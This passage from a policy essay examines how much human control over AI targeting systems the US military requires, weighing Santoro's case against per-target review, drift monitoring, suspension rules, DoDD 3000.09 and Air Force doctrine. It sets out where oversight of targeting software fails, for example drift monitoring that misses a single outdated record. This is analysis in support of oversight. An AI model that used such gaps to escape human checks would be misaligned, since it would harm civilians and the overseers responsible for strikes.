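Some researchers doubt that anyone should rely on a person to correct such systems during an attack. Michael Santoro, a management professor writing for the Modern War Institute, calls attempts to do so "structurally fragile". His example is a white van that intelligence has linked to a threat. A soldier might judge the van by its movements, timing and surroundings. Santoro argues that if these cues are systematic enough to guide a person, designers can put them into a model, and if they are not, the soldier is relying on intuition, which stress and fatigue can distort.

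Against the possible objection that combat is too unpredictable for a model to learn, Santoro argues that a situation too new for a model trained on extensive data will probably also defeat one tired person with seconds to decide. Designers and commanders should instead decide beforehand how to balance missed threats against harm to civilians. Operators would still watch for signs that the whole system was going wrong, such as a drift in the kind of targets it selects, but they would not second-guess each target.

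The argument is convincing under Santoro's condition that the operator has "no more information than the system itself possesses", and the experiments on automation bias support it. But people have stopped or questioned attacks because they had other information, which a model can't use unless it receives it. The helicopter crews in Uruzgan saw colourful clothing, and MSF's staff in Kunduz knew that the building under fire was their hospital and telephoned to say so.

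Watching for drift in the system's behaviour would also miss some serious errors. A single outdated record among 1,000 correct ones doesn't change the overall pattern. Even an increase in false targets can be detected only when someone finds out what the strikes hit. Four months after the Minab strike, Central Command had still not ordered its fullest review of it.

Testing before use has limits too. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) warns that a targeting model trained in one environment can produce confident wrong answers in another, and that neither operators nor current systems can be relied on to notice. Designers can't test every environment, and a reviewer may not realise that the model has entered a new one.

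*The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) argues for meaningful human control of the Pentagon's AI. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, from INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, would allow more freedom for systems that combine intelligence or classify sensor data, but would require immediate human evaluation and approval for designating and attacking a target. This keeps someone responsible for the decision to attack, but it gives the software more freedom at the stage where it can discard conflicting evidence before anyone sees it.

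Bo (2025), in *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, doubts that anyone can cleanly separate human from machine errors in such systems, since people label the data, set the parameters and act on the output. Bo identifies many points of control over a system's life, which seems a better guide to placing checks than a choice between design and real time. An expiry block, for instance, is a design decision about how much doubt to accept, but it works only if a person looks at new evidence before the strike. Bo also notes that states have not agreed on how accurate an autonomous weapon must be, so designers have no accepted error rate to build to.

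Another proposal would create a power to stop the whole AI system. In *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), Brian Hudson borrows the error budget from software engineering, where a team stops releasing new versions once failures exceed an agreed level. Credible evidence of grave civilian harm would trigger a temporary suspension of the system in similar missions, an independent review and a public explanation. According to Hudson, the Red Cross has recommended retesting or suspending military AI when doubts arise about its reliability or lawful use.

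Suspension would be difficult in practice. Hudson writes that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran, so suspending it could have stopped most of the campaign or sent planners back to older methods that too few people were trained to use. A narrower rule might suspend only strikes on buildings whose records came from the same source and had evidence of the same age. It would also give a command a reason to keep some staff practiced in working without the software.

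### What US rules require

The main U.S. rule on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which updates a 2012 directive. Weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive also requires testing and a way for people to intervene if a weapon starts to behave in unintended ways. It does not require a person to approve every shot, and Santoro points out that it leaves open where and how people exercise their judgment.

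Senior officials must review some weapons, but the deputy secretary of defense can waive most of the review for "urgent military need". A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through one. According to Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, some weapons that can act autonomously count as semi-autonomous only because of policy.

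The directive is a poor fit for software that recommends targets to a person. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a news report from June 2026, says the directive does not cover the use of newer AI or specify how to test it. A House version of the defence bill would require guidelines for AI that influences target development, weapon choice or recommendations to attack, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* would go further and treat kill-chain software as a weapon system in its own right.

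On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days (by 3 September) and review it every year. The Pentagon does not appear to have published an update.

CNN reported in 2026 that the law makes commanders responsible for decisions to kill but sets no explicit limits on where in the kill chain they may use AI. Defense Secretary Hegseth told senators that "humans make decisions" and that AI was not making lethal ones, but that doesn't settle how much evidence those humans must see.

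Joint targeting doctrine may contain more detail, but the April 2026 version is not public. *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?* (Wondrasek, 2026) quotes a passage about "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". If the person only monitors, the system acts unless someone objects, as in Patriot's automatic mode. That could be reasonable against incoming missiles, but for a strike on a building it would remove the pause in which someone could ask for newer evidence.

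The U.S. Air Force reissued its targeting doctrine on 1 May. According to its *Doctrine Quarterly* (2026), the new edition adds requirements for reducing civilian harm, but the Pentagon has cut most of the specialists who did that work.

The wording of the Air Force instruction of 8 June makes some checks firmer than others. Targeting analysts in flying units "will" validate a target's location data and the weapon calculations. If they change a higher headquarters' weapon solution, they "will" make sure the officer with authority over the attack knows before the mission. But their chief only "should" use them for quality control of assigned targets and to prevent friendly fire. Asking whether a building is still a naval base would most naturally come under quality control. The firmest requirements therefore concern hitting the chosen point accurately, which American forces apparently did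 in Minab.

No published American rule appears to require an expiry date that blocks a strike, a parallel run before a command removes a role, planted false targets, or a minimum time for reviewing a target. Units can fill some of these gaps. An article in The Cove, an Australian Army publication, offers five draft procedures for units that use AI in targeting, because formal doctrine doesn't yet include any. In the US Air Force, a wing's senior intelligence officer already has to write local procedures and checklists for targeting staff. That officer could require a recent image of every building before a crew takes off, but a wing that found a school in the image would still need someone at the higher headquarters to answer its call.
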